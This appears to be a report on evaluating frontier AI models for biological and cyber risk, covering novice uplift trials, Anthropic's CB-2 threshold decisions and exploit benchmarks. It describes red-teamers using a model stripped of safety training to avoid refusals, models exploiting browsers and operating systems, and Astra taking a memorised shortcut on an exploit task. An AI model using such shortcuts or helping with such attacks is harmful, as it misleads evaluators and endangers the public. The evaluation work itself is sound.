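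Partial progress could matter a great deal outside the trial. Someone who has reached the last step after eight weeks may only need more time, while someone who never worked out which materials to ask for may need an expert. But if most people fail at the last step, getting more people to it does not produce many more successes.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean no uplift

A test for statistical significance checks whether chance could easily have produced the observed difference if the models had no effect. If it could have, the models may have had no effect, or the trial may have been too small to detect one. The interval for the main outcome is wide, running from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three-quarters and with models more than doubling it.

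The trial was not small for its field, but far fewer people finished the core tasks than the researchers expected. They had assumed that 18.8 per cent would finish with the internet alone and 40.4 per cent with models. At those rates, a trial with about 75 people in each group would have had a 90 per cent chance of a significant result. Only 6.6 per cent of the control group finished, and at that rate the chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success was about 36 per cent. Doubling the odds would have meant a completion rate of about 12 per cent, or nine or ten people, in the group with models.

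The Active Site trial is better evidence against very large effects. A fivefold increase in completion is well outside its interval, and Anthropic had treated a fivefold uplift as a significant additional risk in its written planning trial of Claude Opus 4. The comparison is rough because the two trials measured different things. But a developer that considered even a doubling of risk unacceptable could not use the Active Site result to show that these models were safe.

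The low completion rates surprised most forecasters too. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of novices would finish with the internet alone and 27 per cent with models. The virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30 and 40 per cent, while the superforecasters predicted 8 and 16 per cent. Experts had expected models to take longer than they did to match the best virologists on the VCT, yet they overestimated how much novices would achieve with such models.

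The trial changed forecasts of a large outbreak only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Their median estimate would rise to 0.7 per cent if a repeat of the trial found that 25 per cent of people with models finished, compared with 5 per cent of those without. They expected a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to raise the risk of an outbreak much less than fivefold, presumably because an attacker also needs the intention, the materials and a way to spread the disease.

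### What limited the people who had models

When planning the trial, the researchers expected models to help most with molecular cloning, and assumed that access to them would raise the success rate from 58.5 to 85.5 per cent. Models actually helped least with this task, and the success rate was 18 per cent without them and 16 per cent with them.

Judging by the chat logs, this may be because participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, while cloning required the models to analyse genetic sequences and recommend specific materials, which they often got wrong. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but were no quicker to submit a correct one. An expert might have spotted the errors, but novices had little way to detect them until the experiment failed.

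Participants also probably left much of the models' ability unused. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40 per cent never uploaded an image. Most VCT questions include an image, and a photograph is often the easiest way for a beginner to show a problem they cannot describe. However, neither the amount of use nor the number of images predicted success at cell culture.

People in both groups most often named YouTube as a helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups reported similar frustration and effort, so people with models were probably disappointed in the models and not just by the difficulty of the work.

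These problems suggest that taking the VCT differs from advising a novice. In the VCT, a virologist has already noticed the relevant facts and put them into precise technical language, and the model only has to judge a list of statements. A novice has to notice that something is wrong, decide which details matter, ask a useful question, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one. The VCT score measures only the model's answers, which are one part of this process.

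### Larger gains at a computer

A second study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), tested novices on questions and computer tasks from eight biology benchmarks, including the VCT, rather than on laboratory work. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience mostly completed one coding task each, under one of the same two conditions. Participants could spend up to 13 hours on the longest tasks.

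Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate as the controls (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of answering correctly, so it is somewhat larger than the ratio of their accuracies. After adjustment for differences between people and questions, accuracy was about 5 per cent for the controls and a little over 17 per cent for the novices with models, or roughly three and a half times as high. That is still a big improvement, and the whole interval is well above 1, the value that would mean no effect.

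On the VCT, novices scored 5.1 per cent with the internet alone and 27.7 per cent with models, while experts without AI scored 22.2 per cent. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4 per cent without models and 41.3 per cent with them, again beating the experts. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed the comparison.

Even so, the models often did better without the novices. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2 per cent alone, while novices with access to models scored 25.3 per cent. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the figures were 60.5 and 42.2 per cent. More than four-fifths of the participants with models tried to check the answers they got. But a novice who overrules a more knowledgeable model will often replace a right answer with a wrong one, and Zhang and colleagues found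 that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Deferring is dangerous when the models are wrong, as they often were on the cloning task in Active Site's trial, and a novice can't easily tell when that is the case.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, was an exception. Novices with models scored 27.8 per cent, while the best model alone scored 21.1 per cent. But a few participants had found the questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early, so the difference may not show much about human skill.

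Only one of the eight benchmarks, a long virology exercise, showed no uplift. People with the internet alone scored 58.2 per cent, and people with models scored 53.4 per cent. The researchers had given every participant the main scientific paper they needed, so nobody had to find it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes the comparison less reliable. If supplying the paper explains the result, much of the benefit on other tasks may have come from finding the right information, and a determined person with more time might find some of it without AI.

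The study's participants also differed from typical novices, as some had experience testing models or writing prompts. Another limit is that all the written and multiple-choice results came from the same ten people. On one coding task about DNA design, people with models averaged 77.8 per cent, compared with 16.7 per cent for people without them. Active Site's participants, however, had struggled to get correct sequences from models of about the same generation. The tasks were different, but the comparison suggests that people with programming experience may get much more out of a model than the average undergraduate does.

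### Tacit knowledge and practical skill

The two studies can both be right. Zhang and colleagues measured whether people could submit correct answers, which a participant could do by copying what a model wrote. Active Site measured whether people could produce a physical result that passed an objective test, so a participant who copied a correct answer would still have to produce that result.

Biologists often explain the gap with tacit knowledge. Some of this is advice that people could write down but seldom do, such as what a particular kind of failure tends to look like. Colleagues usually pass it on in conversation. The VCT is an attempt to measure this kind of knowledge, and the scores suggest that models have learned a lot of it. Tacit knowledge also includes skills that a written test cannot measure, such as keeping a steady hand, maintaining sterile conditions and recognising healthy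 cells. People usually learn these by practising next to someone who already has them.

In the Active Site trial, more than half of the people with only the internet succeeded at cell culture, which depends on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye. Far fewer succeeded at molecular cloning, where much of the difficulty was choosing the right materials. This suggests that manual skill was not the main barrier. With eight weeks, unlimited attempts and videos to watch, many novices seem able to learn at least some manual skills without a teacher or a model. This weakens the argument that the need for tacit knowledge keeps weapons out of reach, and better advice on planning could matter more than the trial's overall result suggests.

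The trial was also easier than a real project. Participants did not have to buy materials, equip a laboratory or combine the tasks into a single process, and Hong and colleagues had simplified some tasks, especially cloning. The results therefore provide little evidence about how many people could complete a whole project on their own, with or without AI.

An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States shows how much such results depend on the task. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five used the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five used only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with the model succeeded and one without it did. After a second attempt,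 four people with the model and three without it had succeeded.

If the model had no effect, chance alone would produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. Staff also gave hints to people who got stuck, which may have helped the control group catch up. The researchers' observations from the pilot are more useful than this comparison. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could take in video and speech kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The o1 model did not have this problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

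Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that uplift trials should aim for detailed observation instead of statistical significance, because the trials will usually be small and people differ so much in aptitude and motivation. They recommend choosing a procedure that almost nobody can complete without AI, since there is little room for uplift when most of the control group can already do the task. The Active Site trial shows that this advice can be taken too far, because researchers learn little from the final results if hardly anyone succeeds with AI either.

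Their other recommendation largely solves that problem. They suggest splitting a procedure into segments and letting every participant attempt each one, even after failing the one before. Researchers could then see which segments a model helps with, including hard ones that most participants would otherwise never reach. The results could also supply estimates for the stages of a threat model, though multiplying averages can understate overall success.

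Hong and colleagues describe other public studies of hands-on laboratory work, including ones by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, as rare and either small or short. Anthropic's later trials with PhD biologists used written exercises. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk from SecureBio's AI team, reports that the team validated AI-generated protocols in real laboratories, which is some evidence that models' written advice can work in practice. But a novice with a sound protocol can still fail by not recognising a mistake in carrying it out, so this is evidence about the quality of the advice more than about uplift.

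### How quickly the results go out of date

Active Site tested models from mid-2025 and published the results in February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during the trial, but participants could use them only for the last part of it. OpenAI's best VCT score rose from 43.8 per cent with o3 to about 54 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol in a little over a year.

The increase in VCT scores alone does not show that newer models would help novices more in the laboratory. To find out whether they would, researchers would need several trials of models with different scores, as medical researchers had for the rate of kidney decline. With one large trial, they know roughly what happened at one level of ability, but not how steeply uplift rises as ability increases.

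The reasons for failure in 2025 are a better guide to what may have changed. Wrong sequences and materials were a major obstacle in cloning, and better models, specialised biology tools and software that checks its own output could reduce such errors. Hong and colleagues note that such tools had already appeared by the time they published. If cloning was the bottleneck and newer models have removed it, completion could rise sharply even if models are no better at teaching manual skills. Novices' difficulty asking good questions may ease more slowly, as people get used to working with AI and models get better at prompting them for missing details.

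This makes the trial's reassuring findings more likely to go out of date than its worrying ones. The upper limit of 2.62 on the uplift for a typical task applied to particular models used by people with four hours of training, and newer models could exceed it. The evidence that models sped up cell culture is unlikely to go out of date, because a newer model should be able to give at least as much help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

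After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected only slow change. Their median prediction was that 7 per cent of people with models would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, rising to 11 per cent in 2030. They may be right, since their first predictions for the laboratory had been too high. But 7 per cent is hardly more than the control group achieved without AI, and the institute's earlier panel had been wrong by at least five years about when a model would match the best virologists on the VCT.

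## How are biological thresholds judged once models pass the tests?

AI companies release new models faster than anyone can finish a laboratory trial of the old ones, so they judge biological thresholds mostly from evidence they can gather more quickly. Anthropic has published the most detail about how it does this. It calls its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel ones CB-2. By 2026, its models were passing most of the automated tests for both.

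### Safeguards without a verdict

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May 2025, it had not decided whether the model had crossed the threshold that has since become CB-1. About a year later, Anthropic still found the question difficult to answer with full confidence for Claude Mythos 5, a much stronger model. By then it treated its strongest models as having CB-1 capabilities unless there was compelling evidence that they did not.

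OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. It rated the product High for biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and described the rating as a precaution. Both companies applied extra safeguards to requests for help with weapons, but OpenAI declared that a threshold applied, while Anthropic left that question open.

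Anthropic had introduced the stricter safeguards at what it considered a reasonable cost, so a firm conclusion on CB-1 would have changed little. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview explains that the company may analyse a threshold in less detail if it already has the safeguards needed to keep the risk low.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic says its models had reached a "zone of ambiguity", where a model is clearly close to a threshold but the evidence can't settle which side it is on. Once a model passes the quick biology tests, those tests can no longer show that its risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either.

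Passing the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) can be weak evidence that a model could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic counts a score as notable if it at least matches the virologists' average of 22.1 per cent. Mythos Preview scored 57.4 per cent, and any comparable model will also pass, whether or not it could give such help.

The scores had also stopped distinguishing Anthropic's best models from one another. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 significantly more capable than Mythos Preview across its chemical and biological tests. But on one long virology task, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below the 0.80 mark. Anthropic attributed the drop to Mythos 5 giving shorter answers and skipping small steps that earned points.

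Even the way a test is run can change how models rank. Anthropic later updated its version of the VCT to support newer models' settings. Claude Opus 5 scored 59 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 56 on the old version, but on the new one Opus 5 scored 55 and Mythos 5 scored 59. These differences are too small to matter for safety, but if a policy had set its pass mark at 57 per cent, the update would have changed which model passed.

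### The evidence on Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Mythos Preview in April 2026 to a limited group of partners, who could use it only for defensive cybersecurity. It was the first model the company assessed under its rewritten policy. Anthropic left out biology tests that an earlier model had saturated and used automated tests, expert opinion and trials with biologists.

| Test | Anthropic's mark | Result |
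|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.94 |
| VCT | At least 22.1% | 57.4% |
| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' screening | Working designs for all ten pathogens | Not met |
| Predicting and designing genetic sequences | Better than 75% of human specialists; a higher mark for beating the best one | Lower mark met, higher mark not met |
| Expert ratings, CB-1 | Median uplift of at least 2 out of 4 | 2 |
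| Expert ratings, CB-2 | At least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, give a 4 | None did |
| Protocol trial | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18 on average | 4.3 |
| Planning trial for a novel weapon | One credible plan that owed a lot to the model | None |

The expert ratings came from red-teaming, in which people act as attackers to find out what a system makes possible. More than a dozen specialists in fields such as virology and biosecurity worked through a catastrophic scenario with the model and then rated its help. A 2 meant the model gave specific, usable information and saved an expert meaningful time. A 3 meant it was as good as consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 meant it offered insights that few experts could provide. Only two biology experts gave a 3.

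The experts valued the model's breadth. It could condense weeks of reading across several fields into one session, and it seemed to help people most with subjects they knew least about. One expert warned that this benefit might be partly an illusion, because people have trouble spotting errors outside their own field. The model also tended to propose complicated designs over simple ones that were more likely to work, and its guesses were worded as confidently as established facts.

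In the protocol trial, 12 biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for producing a difficult virus. Other scientists had already published the method. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure. People using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these failures, compared with 6.6 for people using Claude Opus 4.6. The best protocol still had two. The model working alone averaged 4.0 over five attempts, so the biologists may have added little.

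If all 18 failures were equally likely and independent, a model averaging 4.3 per protocol would produce a flawless protocol less than 1% of the time, while one averaging 1.8, Anthropic's mark, would do so about 15% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how a drop of two or three failures in the average could take a model from almost never producing a flawless protocol to doing so fairly often. Counting failures therefore gives earlier warning than waiting for a flawless protocol.

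Anthropic classed this trial as a test for known weapons and kept the CB-1 safeguards despite the poor result. The trial also bears on novel weapons, because a model that can't help trained biologists complete a published procedure is unlikely to help them complete an unpublished one. The planning trial gave more direct evidence on novel weapons. Ten biologists each used the model to plan a catastrophic biological agent, and expert graders found technical gaps in even the best plans.

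Anthropic concluded from this evidence that Mythos Preview had not crossed CB-2. It cited the model's weak open-ended reasoning, poor strategic judgement and difficulty sorting promising hypotheses from bad ones. These are good reasons if the threshold is about replacing a leading expert, but the policy in force at the time did not describe it that way.

### Did the new wording clarify the threshold or raise it?

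Under the April policy, a model crossed CB-2 if it could "significantly help" threat actors such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts. By an ordinary reading, a model that saves experts meaningful time significantly helps such a team. Anthropic accepted that under "a very literal reading" Mythos Preview and many other models already gave this kind of help by making people more productive in general. But it argued that CB-2 was meant to mark a major change in what attackers could do, like the change that might come from constant access to a world-leading expert. It expected to revise the threshold's wording.

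The revision took effect on 26 May 2026.

| | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps | Functionally substitutes for scarce human expertise |
| Who benefits | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams backed by experts | A well-resourced team that would otherwise need to recruit a world-leading specialist |
| What they achieve | Making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | The whole process from design and testing to deployment |
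| How bad the harm could be | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Anthropic wrote in the changelog that it made the change to "better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas, a site that monitors changes to companies' terms, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that Anthropic described the change as a clarification, not a substantive revision.

Decent evidence supports that description. Anthropic was already testing for something close to expert replacement in April, and it published its reasoning before it changed the policy. It also pointed to an older version of the policy, which described raising a team of new PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state weapons programme. The new wording is easier to meet in one respect, because it covers weapons about as harmful as COVID-19 as well as far worse ones.

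However, the same model can cross one version of the threshold and not the other. Anthropic judged Mythos 5, the next model to advance its frontier, under the new wording and found that it fell short. But the company also thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams developing novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". That is hard to distinguish from significantly helping a team backed by experts. Anthropic could still have argued that the weapons would not be far worse than COVID-19, but Mythos 5 would probably have crossed the old threshold as written. The revision clarified what Anthropic had been testing for, but it also raised the published threshold.

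Whether the new threshold tracks the danger better depends on how many groups lack only a leading expert. In a hypothetical case, two teams each have a leading expert and a 5 per cent chance of success, while 20 teams without one each have a 0.1 per cent chance. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.12. A model that doubles the expert teams' chances raises this to 0.22, while one that gives the other 20 teams a 5 per cent chance raises it to 1.1. In this example, Anthropic is right that replacing the expert is the much larger danger. But doubling the expert teams' chances still nearly doubles the risk, and a model that did only that would not cross the new threshold.

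### A closer call on Mythos 5

Anthropic described its decision on Mythos 5 as "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than its earlier ones. The strongest evidence that the model had crossed CB-2 came from a harmless exercise in plant biology. Six biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, two of them world-leading experts, and the other three were general microbiologists.

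Two of the three generalist teams outscored all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI. These results are close to what the CB-2 wording describes, since people with general training matched leading specialists by using the model. But six teams is a very small sample, the problem was defensive, and nobody tested the written plans on real plants.

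Anthropic gave weight to two other results. Mythos 5 did well at predicting which altered forms of a harmless virus would assemble correctly, even when it had access to misleading training data that made earlier models do worse. The company took this as a sign of better scientific judgement. Several red-teamers also reported that the model had done work they would otherwise have hired a specialist consultant to do.

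The opposing evidence included a second planning trial, in which five teams each had a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of AI models. Scrutiny revealed critical gaps in every plan. Across the tests, the model seldom produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It tended to accept a user's framing, and sometimes carried out plans even after noticing flaws in them. Anthropic also argued that models generally do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and that getting the best science out of them still takes a lot of expertise.

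Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was close to the CB-2 threshold but had not crossed it, although it thought the model might be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. It added safeguards anyway. The version for general release, Claude Fable 5, has classifiers that restrict frontier biology research as well as obvious weapons work. When they detect such a request in Anthropic's own apps, a less capable model answers it. Vetted researchers can apply to use the biological abilities of Mythos 5 itself.

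### The same verdict on later models

Anthropic repeated the plant exercise with Mythos 5.1, using two specialist teams and three generalist teams. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their submissions from the generalists'. The best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure and received the highest score for innovation. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

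The red-teamers were less impressed. The biology experts again gave a median rating of 2, and those who had tested both models rated the new one no higher than Mythos 5. Two chemistry experts gave the new model a 3 and another gave it a 0, meaning it provided no useful information beyond textbooks and simple web searches. No expert had yet given any Anthropic model a 4.

Anthropic listed four weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Two of them, weak ideas and poor strategic judgement, carried over from Mythos 5. The two new ones were that the model misrepresented the findings of scientific papers and was poorly calibrated about technical details, such as how much laboratory space and staff a plan would need. Mythos 5.1 almost never invented citations, as earlier models sometimes had, but it occasionally drew the wrong conclusion from a real paper. Non-experts find that error harder to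 catch, so it is a fair reason to doubt that the model can replace an expert.

Anthropic kept the wider biology safeguards for Mythos 5.1. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the company also extended them to its cheaper line of models. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5, like Mythos 5.1, as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, because it had not overcome several of the weaknesses found in Mythos 5.1.

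Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same split between a general version with strong biology safeguards and a version for approved organisations. Organisations can apply to use the latter for beneficial biomedical research.

### How much can a few experts settle?

The CB-2 decisions depend heavily on the opinions of small groups. If none of 13 experts gives a model a 4, and they are a fair sample of the experts Anthropic might have asked, then probably fewer than 21 per cent of all such experts would give a 4, which is below the third that Anthropic treated as a sign of CB-2. With only three experts, as in the chemistry panel for Mythos 5.1, the share could be as high as 63 per cent. A panel that small provides weak evidence, especially when its ratings range from 0 to 3.

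Expert judgement also takes time, and Anthropic had no quick alternative. Anthropic considers its automated tests necessary but not sufficient for models of this class. It plans to retire the DNA-screening test because it doubts that the scores reflect whether a design would work in a laboratory.

Weak elicitation can also make a model look less capable than it is. In the genetic-sequence test, human specialists had two or three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and an allowance of a million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write). At Anthropic's prices for Mythos 5.2, a million tokens cost at most $40 at standard speed, and a serious attacker would be willing to spend more. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a day, twice the tokens and eight reports from earlier attempts, its scores improved on every measure. The reports may have helped more than the larger allowance,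 but the improvement shows that the model could do better than it did under the standard test conditions.

The red-teaming had a similar problem. To avoid refusals, the experts mostly used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without its safety training. Anthropic suspects that the disqualifying weaknesses were somewhat worse in this version, and said this modestly reduced its confidence. It defended its conclusion by noting that the same weaknesses were easy to find in the final model, and that better prompting and tools only partly fixed them. Gaps in ideas and knowledge remained even when people kept trying.

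Anthropic did not publish an independent assessment of its CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.1. Outsiders took part in the testing, including Dyno Therapeutics, which graded the model's work on the genetic-sequence tests, and Frontier Design Group, which helped run the plant exercise. An independent assessment would go further by reviewing all the evidence, including the unpublished parts, and deciding whether it supports the conclusion. Anthropic's policy does not require one for a model near CB-2. The published evidence favours "not crossed", mainly because the experts' complaints were so consistent from one model to the next. An independent review would still be useful, since the decision now depends on how much weight to give those complaints against results like the plant exercise.

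### The uneven burden of proof

A model crosses the CB-2 threshold only if it lets a team complete the entire process of designing and deploying a novel weapon. Anthropic can therefore conclude that a model hasn't crossed it if the model seems to fall short at one step, but would need good evidence about every important step to show that it has. The company can't ethically test the whole process.

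Requiring a model to pass every test before it counts as dangerous can produce a wrong answer even if everyone is honest. Suppose the process requires eight abilities, and a model that has an ability passes the test for it 90 per cent of the time. A model with all eight would pass every test only 43 per cent of the time (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43), so evaluators would wrongly clear it 57 per cent of the time. Adding tests would make this error more likely.

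A missing step can stop an attack, which supports Anthropic's reasoning. If neither the model nor anyone on the team can supply a crucial idea, the model's other abilities may not matter. That argument fails if the team can fill the gap itself or with another tool. In the plant exercise, trained biologists with help from an AI specialist produced plans that the model might not have produced alone. A weakness should therefore count as evidence that a model has not crossed CB-2 only if it would also stop the kind of team the threshold describes.

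Anthropic reverses the burden of proof for CB-1 and assumes that a strong model has crossed the threshold unless there is compelling evidence that it has not. This is partly because crossing CB-1 requires less of the developer. The CB-1 safeguards already exist, while Anthropic recommends that any developer with a model past CB-2 should be able to withstand well-resourced attackers, probably with security close to the fourth of five levels defined by the think tank RAND. Anthropic does not promise to meet that recommendation unilaterally. Similarly, in OpenAI's framework, a Critical rating called for a halt to development, but a High rating did not.

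The strongest reply to the charge of an uneven burden is that Anthropic acted without waiting for a "crossed" verdict. Its plan for a model past CB-2 is to extend its existing protections to more kinds of biological work, and it largely did this for Fable 5, so the verdict made little difference to users. The plan also includes identifying the most worrying routes to a novel weapon and recommending to policymakers how to detect and respond to them.

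The decision not to declare Mythos 5 past CB-2 made more difference to security. If Anthropic had declared the model past that threshold, it would have had to say whether its security met its own recommendation for the industry. Anthropic kept its existing protections against theft, and thought that a sophisticated, determined state attacker could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's unprotected biological abilities. It did not believe such attackers were making this a priority.

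The extra safeguards were also voluntary, since no trigger required them. There is therefore no rule for when Anthropic must apply them to another model or what evidence would justify removing them. Warning levels below CB-2, tied to particular bottlenecks, could turn such precautions into commitments.

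## Do cybersecurity scores track the threat from real attackers?

Benchmarks should work better for cybersecurity than for biology. An AI agent that breaks into a test machine has done much the same thing as a real attacker, whereas a novice with a good written protocol can still fail in the laboratory. The work is digital, so the model can do it without a person, and a computer can check the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes ExploitGym, a collection of 869 challenges. Each target machine holds a freshly generated code, and the model succeeds only if it breaks in and retrieves it. A second AI system then checks that the model used the intended flaw and not a shortcut.

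Testers can also use real software with real flaws, while biologists must use harmless stand-ins. Analysts can compare scores with records of real attacks. In the comparison so far, scores have been good evidence of what models can do but much weaker evidence of who gets attacked and how.

### From puzzles to real networks

Cyber tests range from short puzzles to attacks on the software that people use every day.

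| Kind of test | What the model has to do | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag exercise | Solve a security puzzle to find a hidden piece of text | Large systems, and usually any defence |
| Known flaws | Reproduce or exploit a flaw that someone has already found in real software | Finding the flaw; the answer may be in the training data |
| Cyber range | Move through a simulated network to a set goal, combining many steps | Usually defenders, and any penalty for setting off alarms |
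| Unknown flaws | Find and exploit a new flaw in current software | Choosing victims, staying hidden and profiting from the attack |

Models quickly became too capable for the easier tests to measure. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview ten times on each of 35 puzzles from the Cybench benchmark, and the model succeeded every time. Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative about the best models. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its own capture-the-flag exercise for the same reason.

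The British government's AI Security Institute uses a measure with no maximum score. It estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for the hardest tasks that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8 times a year. Three months later it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

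### Acting on a puzzle score

OpenAI based its first important cyber decision of this period on a score from capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles. GPT-5 solved 27 per cent of them in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76 per cent in November. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), published that December, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach its High threshold, but it did not say that any model had. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High.

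The puzzles were much easier than the attacks on well-defended systems that the threshold describes. OpenAI also had a reason to think that the score overstated the danger. In Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, Fouad Matin of OpenAI said that models had improved mainly because they could work for long periods, which makes brute-force attacks possible. But he added, "In any defended environment this would be caught pretty easily."

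OpenAI was still right to act, because the score had nearly tripled in three months and deciding to prepare takes much weaker evidence than concluding that a model is dangerous.

### Mythos Preview and the decision to restrict access

Anthropic had stronger evidence about Mythos Preview in April 2026. CyberGym tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in open-source software from a short description. Mythos Preview succeeded on its first try 83 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model.

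The gain was much larger in a test on the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox but turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic built the test from 50 groups of the crashes Opus 4.6 had found, and gave each model five attempts per group. Mythos Preview reliably picked out the most useful flaws and exploited them. The test was easier than attacking the real browser because it left out the sandbox and some other defences.

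Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two flaws, so the 250 attempts were much less varied than they seemed. Anthropic removed those flaws and ran the test again, and Mythos Preview still did best. Across both versions, it could use four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and only unreliably. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, scored higher with the two flaws removed, so its first score alone would have understated its ability. Anthropic suspects that it had been spending its time on promising flaws that it couldn't exploit.

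Outside testers reported that Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. They concluded that it could attack at least small company networks with weak security on its own. It failed on a simulated industrial network and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Such results can go out of date quickly. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that a new version of Mythos later became the first model to complete all the simulated attacks the AI Security Institute had at the time.

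Anthropic restricted the model to partners who maintain important software because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, not because of a benchmark score. The company said its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has no cyber threshold, had not required the restriction. Anthropic therefore made one of its most consequential safety decisions without a trigger. The decision seems sound, but no rule would require a competitor with a similar model to do the same.

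### What experts added to Astra's scores

OpenAI had a threshold for Astra. It released the model on 3 September 2026 with a Critical rating, less than a month after first saying it could not rule out Critical abilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's August slowdown as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

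The automated scores could not have settled the question. Astra earned its perfect score on ExploitBench even at the lowest effort setting, but part of that score may have come from memory. OpenAI reports that in one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled.

In the expert-led attacks on a browser and an operating system, the experts supplied the goal, the source code and standard tools, but could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. It had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke through the operating system's protections within 12 hours.

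An automatic check might well have counted the first browser attack as a success against a hardened target. The experts' knowledge of the software mattered because the threshold depends on both whether the attack works and how well protected the target is.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber abilities, got a less alarming result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship. But it did not break into any fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The difference from OpenAI's result may be due to the targets or to the test conditions, since OpenAI's tests had access to the public internet and Irregular's did not. OpenAI was justified in giving more weight to the successes its own experts saw, because a model can fail for lack of time or tools.

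### Twelve successes on one network

In December 2026, the AI Security Institute published results from its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike the institute's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no planted route for the attacker to find, and its security is stronger. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

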